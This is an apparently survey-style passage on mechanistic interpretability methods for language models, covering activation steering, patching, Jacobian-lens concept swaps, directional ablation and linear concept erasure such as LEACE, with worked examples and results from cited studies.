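*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related experiment with lens vectors. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they asked it to report any it detected. They then started the model's answer with a claim to have detected one, so the model only had to name it. Without steering, the most likely word was "elephant", which also ranked high in the lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's turn. This suggested that the model was drawing its answer from that position.

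To test this, they added a single lens vector at every token of the user's turn. The model named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected *lightning*, for example, it reported lightning where its answer called for a concept and not earlier, so the vector had not simply made it say the word at the first opportunity.

The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem. The earlier positions in a scripted answer leave little room for an unrelated noun, so a general bias towards "lightning" might not show until the sentence reaches a point where a noun fits. The researchers also supplied the claim of detection, so the experiment tests whether an injected concept can determine the content of a report, not whether the model can detect the injection.

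Gurnee and colleagues then split each concept's vector into its J-space component and the much larger remainder, and injected each separately at a range of strengths. At its best strength, the J-space component produced a correct report almost as often as a pure lens vector did. The remainder rarely produced a correct report, even at strengths several times larger.

In the corresponding swap test, with all edits scaled to the same size, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials with pure lens vectors, 59% with the J-space components and 5% with the remainders. When the relevant lens coordinates were held at their unedited values at every layer and position, the remainders' effect fell to zero in the swap test and almost to zero in the injection test. The remainders had apparently worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the lens directions.

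Steering with the J-space component works partly because of how lens vectors are defined. The failure of the remainder is more informative, because the remainder contains most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the activations, yet it has almost no separate effect on the model's report.

### Raising a word's score or changing an earlier choice

Steering can show that a direction is enough to change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. A vector may succeed merely by raising the score of one output word. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested this possibility in models that choose among software tools. They averaged the activation at the last prompt token over two or three requests for each tool, then steered from one tool to another by adding the difference between the averages. In eight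 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

These results come from steering at the last layer, where the edit can affect only the first token of the answer. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. Steering between these tools never worked, because their names share a first token and the model then completed the name that fitted the request. At this layer, directly writing the target's first token worked on more pairs than steering did.

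To look for an earlier effect, Wu and colleagues compared the steering vector with an output direction built from the tool names' rows in the unembedding matrix. In the three models they examined in detail, the output direction worked at least as well near the last layer, but the steering vector switched more calls in the middle layers. When they removed the steering vector's components along the output directions of all 15 tools, it made at most 2 successful switches at the last layer, but kept 92–100% of its successful switches at the middle layer where its advantage had been greatest.

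So the middle-layer vector does not depend on directly raising the score of the tool's name, though it might still depend on raising it indirectly. The output direction is the most efficient one for raising a name's score only at the end of the model. At a middle layer, the most efficient direction on average is the name's Jacobian-lens vector, so comparing against that vector would be a stricter test.

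They also found evidence that the steering direction affects the models' choices even without steering. They took the difference between the activations for two requests and patched only its component along the steering vector into the run on the first request. At layers where patching the whole difference had a clear effect, this component alone produced 30–84% of that effect. The model's natural activations therefore vary along this direction in a way that affects its choice, which steering alone could not have shown.

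### Does steering recreate the model's own state?

A steering vector that makes a model translate words into Spanish may put the model into the state it normally enters when translating, or it may produce the same answers in another way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with prompts containing ten worked examples, such as *dog* → *perro*. They also made a second version of each prompt, shuffling the answers among the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then steered the model on the shuffled prompts by adding a function vector at the last token. A function vector averages the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts.

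The reference edit replaces the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and all later ones. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. The table gives the effects of other edits as a share of the reference edit's effect. Effects are measured by the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
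|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Other structured or random directions at full strength | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

At full strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, it had almost no effect. Restoring the model's own activation also had almost no effect, so effective steering at this layer must work in some other way.

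The last row of the table tests whether the effect depended on the vector's direction or only on its size. In Llama, only the intended vector had a large effect. In Qwen, three other structured directions, including the function vector for a different task, worked better than the intended one, and only the random direction was much weaker. Without such comparisons, a successful steering result could therefore be mistaken for evidence about a specific concept.

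Part of this result may simply reflect the choice of early layers, blocks 7 and 8, where the last token's activation may not yet contain much information about the task from the examples. The natural difference would then be small, and transplanting it would have little effect, even if the model forms a similar direction in later layers. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state may lie at other positions or form in later layers. They tested only one task and one layer per model in this comparison.

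A further experiment, on two models and four word tasks, tested how long the effect depends on the added vector by adding it at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, at depths where comparison directions also began to influence the answer. The added vector therefore did not quickly set up a task state that could continue without it.

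By contrast, Shih and colleagues found a case where an edit does change the state a model computes from. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one, including a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then flipped this bit in the activation at the token that recorded it, leaving the written token unchanged. The model's next state matched the result of applying the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other. Editing random subspaces of the same size gave a match in about 2% of cases. When they changed the next move, the model's next state changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a state to compute from rather than a fixed answer.

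On the first version of the puzzle, adding a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, slightly less often than the direct edit. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit, so steering mostly changed other parts of the activation.

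## Patching: replacing part of an activation with another value

Patching replaces a value inside a model with one that the model computed in another context. Steering, by contrast, uses a strength chosen by the researcher and may push an activation far outside its normal range. Putting a patched value into a different run can still create an unusual combination of values.

### Exchanging whole activations

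The simplest kind of patching uses two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt without an edit.
3. Run it on the recipient prompt again, replacing the activation at the matching layer and position with the saved one.

The effect of the patch is the difference between the outputs of runs 2 and 3. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

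One way to score a patch is to ask how far it reduces the logit difference between the original answer and the one the patch should produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, express this as a fraction:

score = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

A score of 0% means no effect, 100% means the two answers have become equally likely, and anything above 100% means the new answer is now more likely. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.75, the score is 50%, but the original answer is still almost six times as likely as the new one. Researchers therefore often also report how many answers change.

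A patch may have no effect because the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, as Lincroft and colleagues infer, or because later layers replaced the patched value. Mazaheri observed such replacement in Qwen3.6-27B, using the prompts that ask for the symbol a table assigns to a passage's language. Later readouts showed no trace of a patch from a passage in another language when it was applied at layer 33 of 64. About half of the effect survived when the patch was applied at layer 36, and nearly all of it survived from layer 39 onwards. Mazaheri's preferred explanation is that later layers can still attend to the unedited passage and identify its language again.

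The choice of donor also affects the results. On a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, Mazaheri patched 42 components under four random assignments of donors to recipients. Between 15 and 23 components had a statistically significant effect, depending on the assignment, but only 14 had one under all four. Most of the results that changed between assignments came from individual attention heads.

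An average can also serve as the donor value. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Gurnee and colleagues took the mean activation over prompts whose first sum was some other number, subtracted the mean over prompts where it was 21, and added the result at a single layer of Claude Opus 4.5. This changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. The same kind of edit worked at around 79% for the product, 42, and only in the last few layers for the final answer, 49. The Jacobian lens first showed each number at about the depth where its edit worked, so here the lens readout agrees with a causal test that doesn't use lens vectors.

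### Patching within a subspace

Patching a whole activation transfers everything in it that differs between the two prompts. For example, an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" may carry the tower's name and height as well as its city. To test a single concept, a researcher can replace only the component along that concept's direction v. The patched activation is then h + (c − h · v)v, where h is the original activation and c is the donor activation's reading along v.

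To patch several directions at once, the researcher replaces the activation's projection onto the subspace they span. The researcher has to patch overlapping directions together because changing the component along one also changes the readings on the others.

### The lens-coordinate swap

The main patching test for the Jacobian lens exchanges two concepts within one activation, so it needs no donor run. Let V = [v_s v_t] be the matrix whose columns are the lens vectors of the source concept, which the model currently represents, and of the target concept, which should take its place. The swap is

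c = V⁺h
h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c = V⁺h gives the two coordinates for which Vc is closest to h. V⁺ equals (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ unless one column of V is a multiple of the other. The function "swap" exchanges the two coordinates.

Take the three-dimensional example again, with h = (2.3, 0.4, 5), *spider* = (1, 0, 0) and *ant* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The readings are 2.3 and 1.70. The pseudoinverse corrects them for the overlap of 0.6 and gives the coordinates (2.0, 0.5), the amounts of *spider* and *ant* that h contains. After the swap the coordinates are (0.5, 2.0), so

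h′ = 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (1.7, 1.6, 5)

The *spider* reading is now 1.70 and the *ant* reading 2.3, so the two readings have changed places. The third entry and the length of the activation stay the same. (The readings exchange exactly only if the two vectors have equal length.)

Using the readings directly would give the wrong result. If a researcher subtracted 2.3 units of *spider* and added 2.3 units of *ant*, the coordinates would become −0.3 and 2.8, so the activation would contain a negative amount of *spider* and more *ant* than it originally contained *spider*.

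Some algebra turns the swap into a form that is easier to compare with steering:

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap moves the activation along the difference between the two lens vectors, by an amount that depends on the activation (1.5 in the example). If neither concept is present, both coordinates are near zero and the edit does almost nothing, so a researcher can apply it at every token position without disturbing unrelated ones. The swap also does nothing if the model represents *spider* in a direction that the *spider* lens vector misses.

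Applying the formula again at the next layer would largely undo the swap. An edit across several consecutive layers therefore has to hold the coordinates at their swapped values, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their swaps as clamped.

### Redirecting an unstated step

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Replacing *spider* with *ant* in its activations at all positions changes the answer to 6. Neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

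Similar edits worked on other kinds of task. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping *fight* for *light* changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme was already affecting earlier words. In another example, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". When they swapped the English lens vectors for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

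A single example can succeed by luck, but the success rates of 54% to 70% reported earlier come from 50 two-hop prompts. Gurnee and colleagues chose each target at random from the same category as the true intermediate. Damage alone would rarely produce these successes, because it wouldn't particularly favor the target's answer, such as the number of legs on an ant.

A more serious worry is that the lens vector for *ant* may itself contain some *6*. The swap would then insert the answer directly, without the model looking anything up. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediates with swapping the answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate's vector worked by carrying the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

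The arithmetic prompt gives stronger evidence, because the same number can replace different intermediates. On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers inserted 63 in two places:

| Swap in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | What the rest of the calculation gives | Top answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42 + 7 | 49 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| *doubled* → *tripled* | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

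The different results in the two cases show that later layers performed the remaining steps on the inserted number. If the vector for 63 had simply carried an answer, it would have pushed the model towards the same output both times. But swapping either number in the first sum, 4 or 17, had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do that addition outside J-space. Swapping the final 7 made the implied answer more likely, but not the top prediction.

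### One swap for many questions

If a lens vector represents a concept in a general form, the same swap should work for any question about the concept. For example, replacing *France* with *China* should change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gives. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 question templates, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. They tried 12 ordered pairs of concepts per template, for a total of 192 trials.

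The target's answer became the top prediction in 76 trials. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals together, and none of 48 for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer and ranked the target's answer lower.

Doubling the size of the edit raised the total to 101, but the doubled edit no longer exchanges the two coordinates. In the *spider* example, it would change them from (2.0, 0.5) to (−1.0, 3.5). The extra successes show that many of the original edits pointed in a useful direction but were too small, though the model may never produce the resulting activations by itself.

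The best predictor of success was how strongly the source concept's lens vector aligned with the activation before the edit. The formula partly explains this, since a small source coordinate gives a small edit. Some swaps may therefore have failed because the model answers questions about small numbers without using J-space, or because it represents those numbers in directions that differ from the lens vectors for the number words. Swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded, so the method does not fail on all numbers, but the model had just computed those numbers, whereas here the number was in the prompt.

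### The J-space component and the remainder

A successful swap shows that lens vectors can redirect the model, but another representation of the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens and split each into its J-space component and the remainder.

In the first test, the swap test described under steering, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swaps succeeded in 59% of trials with the J-space components and 5% with the remainders. All edits were scaled to the same size, although a J-space component with 6–7% of a concept vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length. The test therefore compares how effective the two kinds of direction are per unit of length, rather than how much each contributes at its natural size.

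The second test used 90 two-hop prompts. For each intermediate, such as *China*, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates. A combination of up to 25 lens vectors accounted for only 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance. The table shows how often a swap made the target's answer the top prediction.

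| What the swap exchanges | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space components | 61% |
| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The remainders still changed more than a quarter of the answers. In the last row, the researchers held the original concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unedited run. They conclude, as they did for the injected concepts, that the remainder works mainly by making later layers write the new concept into J-space.

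That reading is plausible, but the clamp both closes one route and keeps supplying the original concept to every later layer. A model that receives *France* from the remainder and *China* from J-space may therefore simply use the concept from J-space. The result shows that the remainder rarely determines the output when the two conflict. The result would be the same if later layers normally combined both sources and gave J-space more weight.

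The split also depends on the choices behind the sparse decomposition, such as the vocabulary. If the vocabulary lacks a phrase, the lens direction for that phrase would fall into the remainder and make the remainder look more important than it is. The result applies to concepts that the model has to report or reason with, since the same kind of swap leaves some of the more automatic tasks unchanged.

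### Patches that open an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues object more generally that patching a subspace can make a model behave as if a concept had changed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

The paper's smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

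Now let the donor have x = 5 and the recipient x = 1, and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has reproduced the donor's output exactly, although neither unit in v transmits the input in a normal run. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit turned it into an effect.

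To look for this in a real model, they used GPT-2 Small and sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them as the giver of something. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" should end with "Mary". To predict the right name, the model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for a direction that encodes this information at layer 8, once in the MLP's hidden layer and once in the residual stream. The MLP's hidden layer is a good place to look for the problem because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

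| Patch | Score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer didn't help, but patching one direction inside it cut the logit difference almost in half. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Removing the corresponding part of the direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only a little. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream, where lens swaps take place, are less prone to this problem. They also expect similar directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through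 the residual stream, and find it implausible that the model uses all of them.

### Learned directions and the reply

Makelov and colleagues found the MLP and residual-stream directions in the table with distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher first proposes a simple causal model of the task, such as "find the position of the repeated name, then choose the other name", and then uses gradient descent to search for a subspace where patching changes the network's answers as the causal model predicts. The method can find variables spread over many neurons. But it selects directions by their effect, so it can also select one that works through a dormant pathway.

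*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that such directions reflect how a network distributes information, and that real activations can have components along directions that later weights ignore. A genuine direction can therefore have a disconnected part too.

They try to show this with the three-unit network, where the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the obvious genuine direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. This example therefore doesn't refute the test, and the residual-stream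 direction in GPT-2 passed it.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right without an edit. They read this as a failure to find anything, and their own searches often reach far higher values, such as 85% for a reasoning task in the model Alpaca. They also show that the score can be about 50% when the model's behaviour hasn't changed, for example if the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the score by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with an effect of 50% each would together change it.

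Makelov and colleagues also report the problem in factual recall, where they trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that patching along such a direction only has to produce the donor's answer for that pair, and many directions could do that. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This addresses overfitting, but a direction that relies on a dormant pathway could still work on new examples.

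### How this applies to lens vectors

Lens vectors avoid part of the problem because the Jacobian lens computes them from general text, not by searching for directions that make a particular swap succeed. The lens also gives no weight to directions that never affect the output, since the output's derivative along them is zero.

However, a derivative measures how the output would change if a unit changed, even if that unit never does. In the three-unit network, the derivative of the output is (0, 2, 1), so the dormant unit gets twice the weight of the unit that carries the input. The rescaled vector in the reply's example has the same direction. The patched activation there was (1, 1.6, 1.8), and 3.2 of the total change of 4 in the output came through the dormant unit. A lens vector can therefore produce the right answer mostly through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

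The clamping experiment is some evidence against this explanation for lens swaps in Claude. When the researchers swapped only the remainders, holding the J-space coordinates fixed removed most of the effect. This suggests that later layers change these coordinates in response to other parts of the activation and that the changes affect the answer, which wouldn't happen if the direction were dormant. But swapping the remainders is also an artificial edit, so the result doesn't show how the model reaches its answer when nothing is edited. A more direct test is to measure how much of the effect of a natural difference between two runs passes through the lens direction.

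### Ignoring, relaying or recombining a value

Even a patch with a natural donor value can be ambiguous, because the model may have used the value in a further step or the value may already have contained the final answer. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, distinguish these cases by choosing a donor for which each would produce a different answer.

They work mainly with a language model of 6.9 million parameters whose modules can communicate only through a shared channel. One module knows who holds each object, and another knows where each person is. In the recipient run, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor run, the football is with Bill in the kitchen. He and Wu take the first module's message from the donor run, insert it into the recipient run and ask where the football is:

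| What the second module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | room |
| Relays the donor's answer | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital |

In a standard patch, relaying and recombining usually predict the same answer. He and Wu demonstrated this with two models that differed only in their training data. For the first model, they randomised the second module's records during training, so that only the first module could learn to work out the answer. A standard patch moved both models to the donor's answer in every case. In the three-answer version, the first model relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the second gave the recombined answer in all 512. The three-answer test was also correct in all 4,096 cases on small reference networks that could only relay or only recombine.

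In the four main models, the inserted message produced the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. He and Wu found that the message worked by changing the query the second module used to search its memory. Restoring the original query brought back the original answer in all but one case, with the donor's message still in place. Inserting only the changed query reproduced the full effect, again in all but one case. In other models with a second route between the modules, patching also revealed that the channel was used where ablation suggested it was almost unnecessary.

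These networks are small, and He and Wu designed them so that every route between modules could be listed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer, generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Patching the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, a clear effect but much less complete than in the small networks.

The arithmetic swaps on Claude have a similar design. When 63 replaces 21, the model should output 49 if it ignores the swap, 63 if it repeats the new value, and 133 if it continues the calculation with 63. The *spider* swap is less informative, because the model would also output 6 if the vector for *ant* already contained the answer.

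### Donor patches on a larger model

Mazaheri applied the same idea to Qwen3.6-27B. The donor and recipient prompts each have their own passage and their own table of languages and symbols. Suppose the donor's passage is in Turkish, the recipient's is in Japanese, and the recipient's table pairs Japanese with K and Turkish with Z. If the patch transfers the language and the model then uses the recipient's table, the model should answer Z. Z doesn't appear in the donor's prompt, so the model can't have copied it from there.

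A patch that only breaks the model would still produce Z about a quarter of the time, because there are four possible answers. Mazaheri therefore subtracts the average rate of the two other wrong answers from the rate of Z. An earlier analysis compared the rate of Z with its rate in the unedited run and produced six false positives.

Patching the residual stream over the last part of the prompt first had a detectable effect at layer 36, where the predicted answer was 11 percentage points more common than the other wrong ones. The gap was 23 to 40 points between layers 39 and 45. But overall accuracy fell from 92% without a patch to 81% at layer 36, about 54% at layers 39 and 42, and 19% by layer 48. Mazaheri interprets only layers 36 to 42, because a later patch replaces so much of the computation that it may carry over a finished result. A patch covering twelve tokens made a clear difference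 to the choice of answer, but a patch at the last token alone did not.

Mazaheri used these patches to test whether a natural difference acts through a lens direction, removing only the component along the donor language's lens vector from the patched activation. At layer 39, this lowered the rate of the predicted answer by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how donors and recipients were paired. Removing the same amount of the activation along a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the components along other languages' lens vectors also had almost no effect on average. The result also held after Mazaheri removed the donor vector's overlap with the vectors of the 19 other languages.

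The lens direction therefore carries part of a difference that the model produced itself, which is better evidence against a dormant pathway than a swap gives. Across layers 39 and 42, removing the direction eliminated only 19–46% of the predicted answers, so more than half of the effect went through something else in the activation.

Mazaheri patched the whole residual stream, the output of the attention block, or the output of a single attention head at layer 39, using the same 80 pairs of prompts for each. The 7.4-fold difference mentioned earlier comes from this comparison, in which patches that moved the readout almost equally had different effects.

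| Measure | Residual stream | Attention output and single head |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the predicted answer's score over the other wrong answers | 2.56 | 0.44 and 0.35 |
| Pairs where the patch newly produced the predicted answer | 29 of 80 | 1 and 0 of 80 |

All three patches improved the rank of the donor's language in the lens readout by similar factors, roughly 40 to 70. The smaller effects on the answer were still real, so the readout was related to behaviour, but the size of the change in the readout was a poor guide to how much a patch would change the answer.

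One possible reason is that an attention block only adds to the residual stream, which still contains everything earlier layers added about the recipient's language. Patching more blocks didn't solve this. When Mazaheri replaced every attention and MLP output from layer 36 to layer 42, the predicted answer was only 2.5 points more common than the other wrong answers, compared with 42.5 points from patching the residual stream at layer 42. The answer may depend on what the stream accumulated before layer 36, or the fourteen outputs from another run may not work together in the recipient's run.

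## Ablation: removing directions from the activations

Ablation is patching with a value that carries little or no information about the current input. If the model then fails at a task, its success depended on what the researcher removed, at least under the test conditions. But a model can use a direction and still give the same answer without it, so an ablation that has no effect is much harder to interpret.

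### Choosing a replacement value

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four values that researchers substitute for a component's output. The simplest is zero. The others are the component's mean output over a set of prompts, its output on one other prompt (as in a donor patch), and its output on the same prompt with random noise added to the token vectors.

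Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, because a component's output may never be near zero in normal use. Replacing the output with zeros or noise can push the model into states it never otherwise enters, and the resulting errors may be weak evidence of what the component does. Using the output's mean, or its value on another prompt, keeps the model closer to normal but deletes only the information that varies between prompts.

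A researcher can replace a component's output on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with its output on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a person's name comes next, since that is true of both prompts. A component that only signals that a name comes next would therefore look unimportant in this test, but important if its output were replaced with zeros.

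Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits, small sets of model components proposed to explain a behaviour, and found that no two had made the same combination of ablation choices. In their own tests, these choices strongly affected how well a circuit seemed to explain the behaviour.

The same choice arises for a direction v of length 1. Directional ablation normally sets the reading h · v to zero, but a researcher can also set it to its average m:

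h − (h · v − m)v

Suppose the *spider* reading averages 1.5 on ordinary text. The example activation, h = (2.3, 0.4, 5), has a reading of 2.3, which is 0.8 above average. Setting the reading to zero puts it 1.5 below average, so the edited activation is more unusual along this direction than the original.

### Removing more than one direction

Removing *spider* = (1, 0, 0) from the example activation gives (0, 0.4, 5). The reading on *ant* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) falls from 1.70 to 0.32. Most of this drop is harmless, because *spider* contributed 1.2 of the original 1.70. The other 0.5 came from the 0.5 units of *ant* in h. The ablation also removes 36% of this *ant* contribution, because part of the *ant* vector lies along *spider*.

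The researcher could instead subtract only the 2 units of *spider* that h contains. This gives (0.3, 0.4, 5), which keeps all of its *ant* but has a *spider* reading of 0.3 instead of zero. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) draws the same distinction for a model's components. Deleting one component's contribution leaves the others intact, whereas projecting out its direction also removes whatever the others write along it. The researcher can do either for components, because the model computes each contribution separately, but the amount of a concept to subtract depends on which other vectors the decomposition includes.

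Overlap also makes the order of removal matter. The table shows four ways of removing both concepts from h.

| Procedure | Result | *Spider* reading | *Ant* reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove *spider*, then *ant* | (−0.19, 0.14, 5) | −0.19 | 0 |
| Remove *ant*, then *spider* | (0, −0.96, 5) | 0 | −0.77 |
| Subtract both original projections at once | (−1.02, −0.96, 5) | −1.02 | −1.38 |
| Remove the joint span | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

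When two directions aren't perpendicular, removing one and then the other brings back some of the first, and subtracting both projections from the original activation h subtracts their overlap twice. To remove the whole space the directions span, the researcher finds perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space, makes them the columns of a matrix Q, and computes h − QQᵀh. If the original directions are perpendicular, all of these procedures give the same result.

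### Erasing a labelled concept

Concept erasure starts from labels instead of a given direction. The researcher has activations from two classes, such as biographies of women and of men, and wants to change them so that no linear classifier can tell the classes apart.

*Null It Out* (2020) removes directions by iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier, projects its weight vector out of the activations, trains a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeats. One round is rarely enough. In the earlier example with two entries, where d = (1, 0) and the best classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), projecting out the weights reduces the distance between the class means from 2.29 standard deviations to 0.49, so a second classifier can still do better than chance. A second round would set the whole activation to zero.

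The procedure needs the second round because it removes the classifier's filter rather than the pattern d, along which the classes differ. Projecting out d leaves only the second entry, which has the same mean in both classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word vectors. Projecting out the difference of means once worked about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the similarities between other words less, although the iterative method scored better on one test of bias.

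*LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest edit that works. Linear classifiers fail exactly when the class means are equal, and of all affine maps that equalise them, LEACE's has the smallest mean squared change. For two classes, it simplifies to

h − (w · (h − μ))d, where w = Σ⁻¹d / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all activations. The map reads with a filter and removes along a pattern, much like the concept-switching map in the section on steering. In the example, it replaces the first entry with the value predicted from the second, so the noise they share remains. If the classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting the first entry to its mean.

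Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ablating a single steering direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and uncorrelated entries of variance 1. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, so directional ablation generally changes them more than necessary, even when it removes the label completely.

### What linear erasure guarantees

He, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, after erasure, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss commonly used to train probes. This guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser and only approximately for new data. Retraining a probe on the fitting data is therefore uninformative, because the probe's AUC has to be 0.5.

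LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear readers. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, and is −1 or 1 equally often in the other. Both classes have the same mean, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. A language model's MLPs are nonlinear, so later layers may still recover a concept that no linear probe can find. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the existing alternatives as stronger in practice but with little guarantee that the concept is gone rather than harder to recover. It proposes an autoencoder whose theoretical guarantees hold under stated conditions on the population.

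A linear reader can also recover the concept within a subgroup. Suppose a researcher erases formality from a set of texts in which three quarters of the formal texts and one quarter of the informal ones are legal. Afterwards, one coordinate has these values:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1 | 2 |
| Other | −1 | 0 |

Formal and informal texts both average 0.5, so the erasure meets its own standard. But among the legal texts alone, a threshold at 1.5 separates formal from informal perfectly. He and colleagues prove that if the concept is associated with a second label, such as the topic, no edit can block linear prediction of the concept both overall and within each topic while keeping any linear information about the topic.

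In experiments on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, concepts remained detectable within groups after LEACE in all four image models tested. The proof concerns means of vectors in general, so it also applies to language models. If a later layer already has the topic from elsewhere in the prompt, for example that the text is legal, it may still be able to recover the erased concept within that topic.

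The guarantee also does not extend to other layers. Later layers can recompute the concept from nonlinear traces, or attention can copy it from unedited positions. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The researcher fits the erasers in layer order, each on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed, because an eraser fitted to the unedited run would not match its input.

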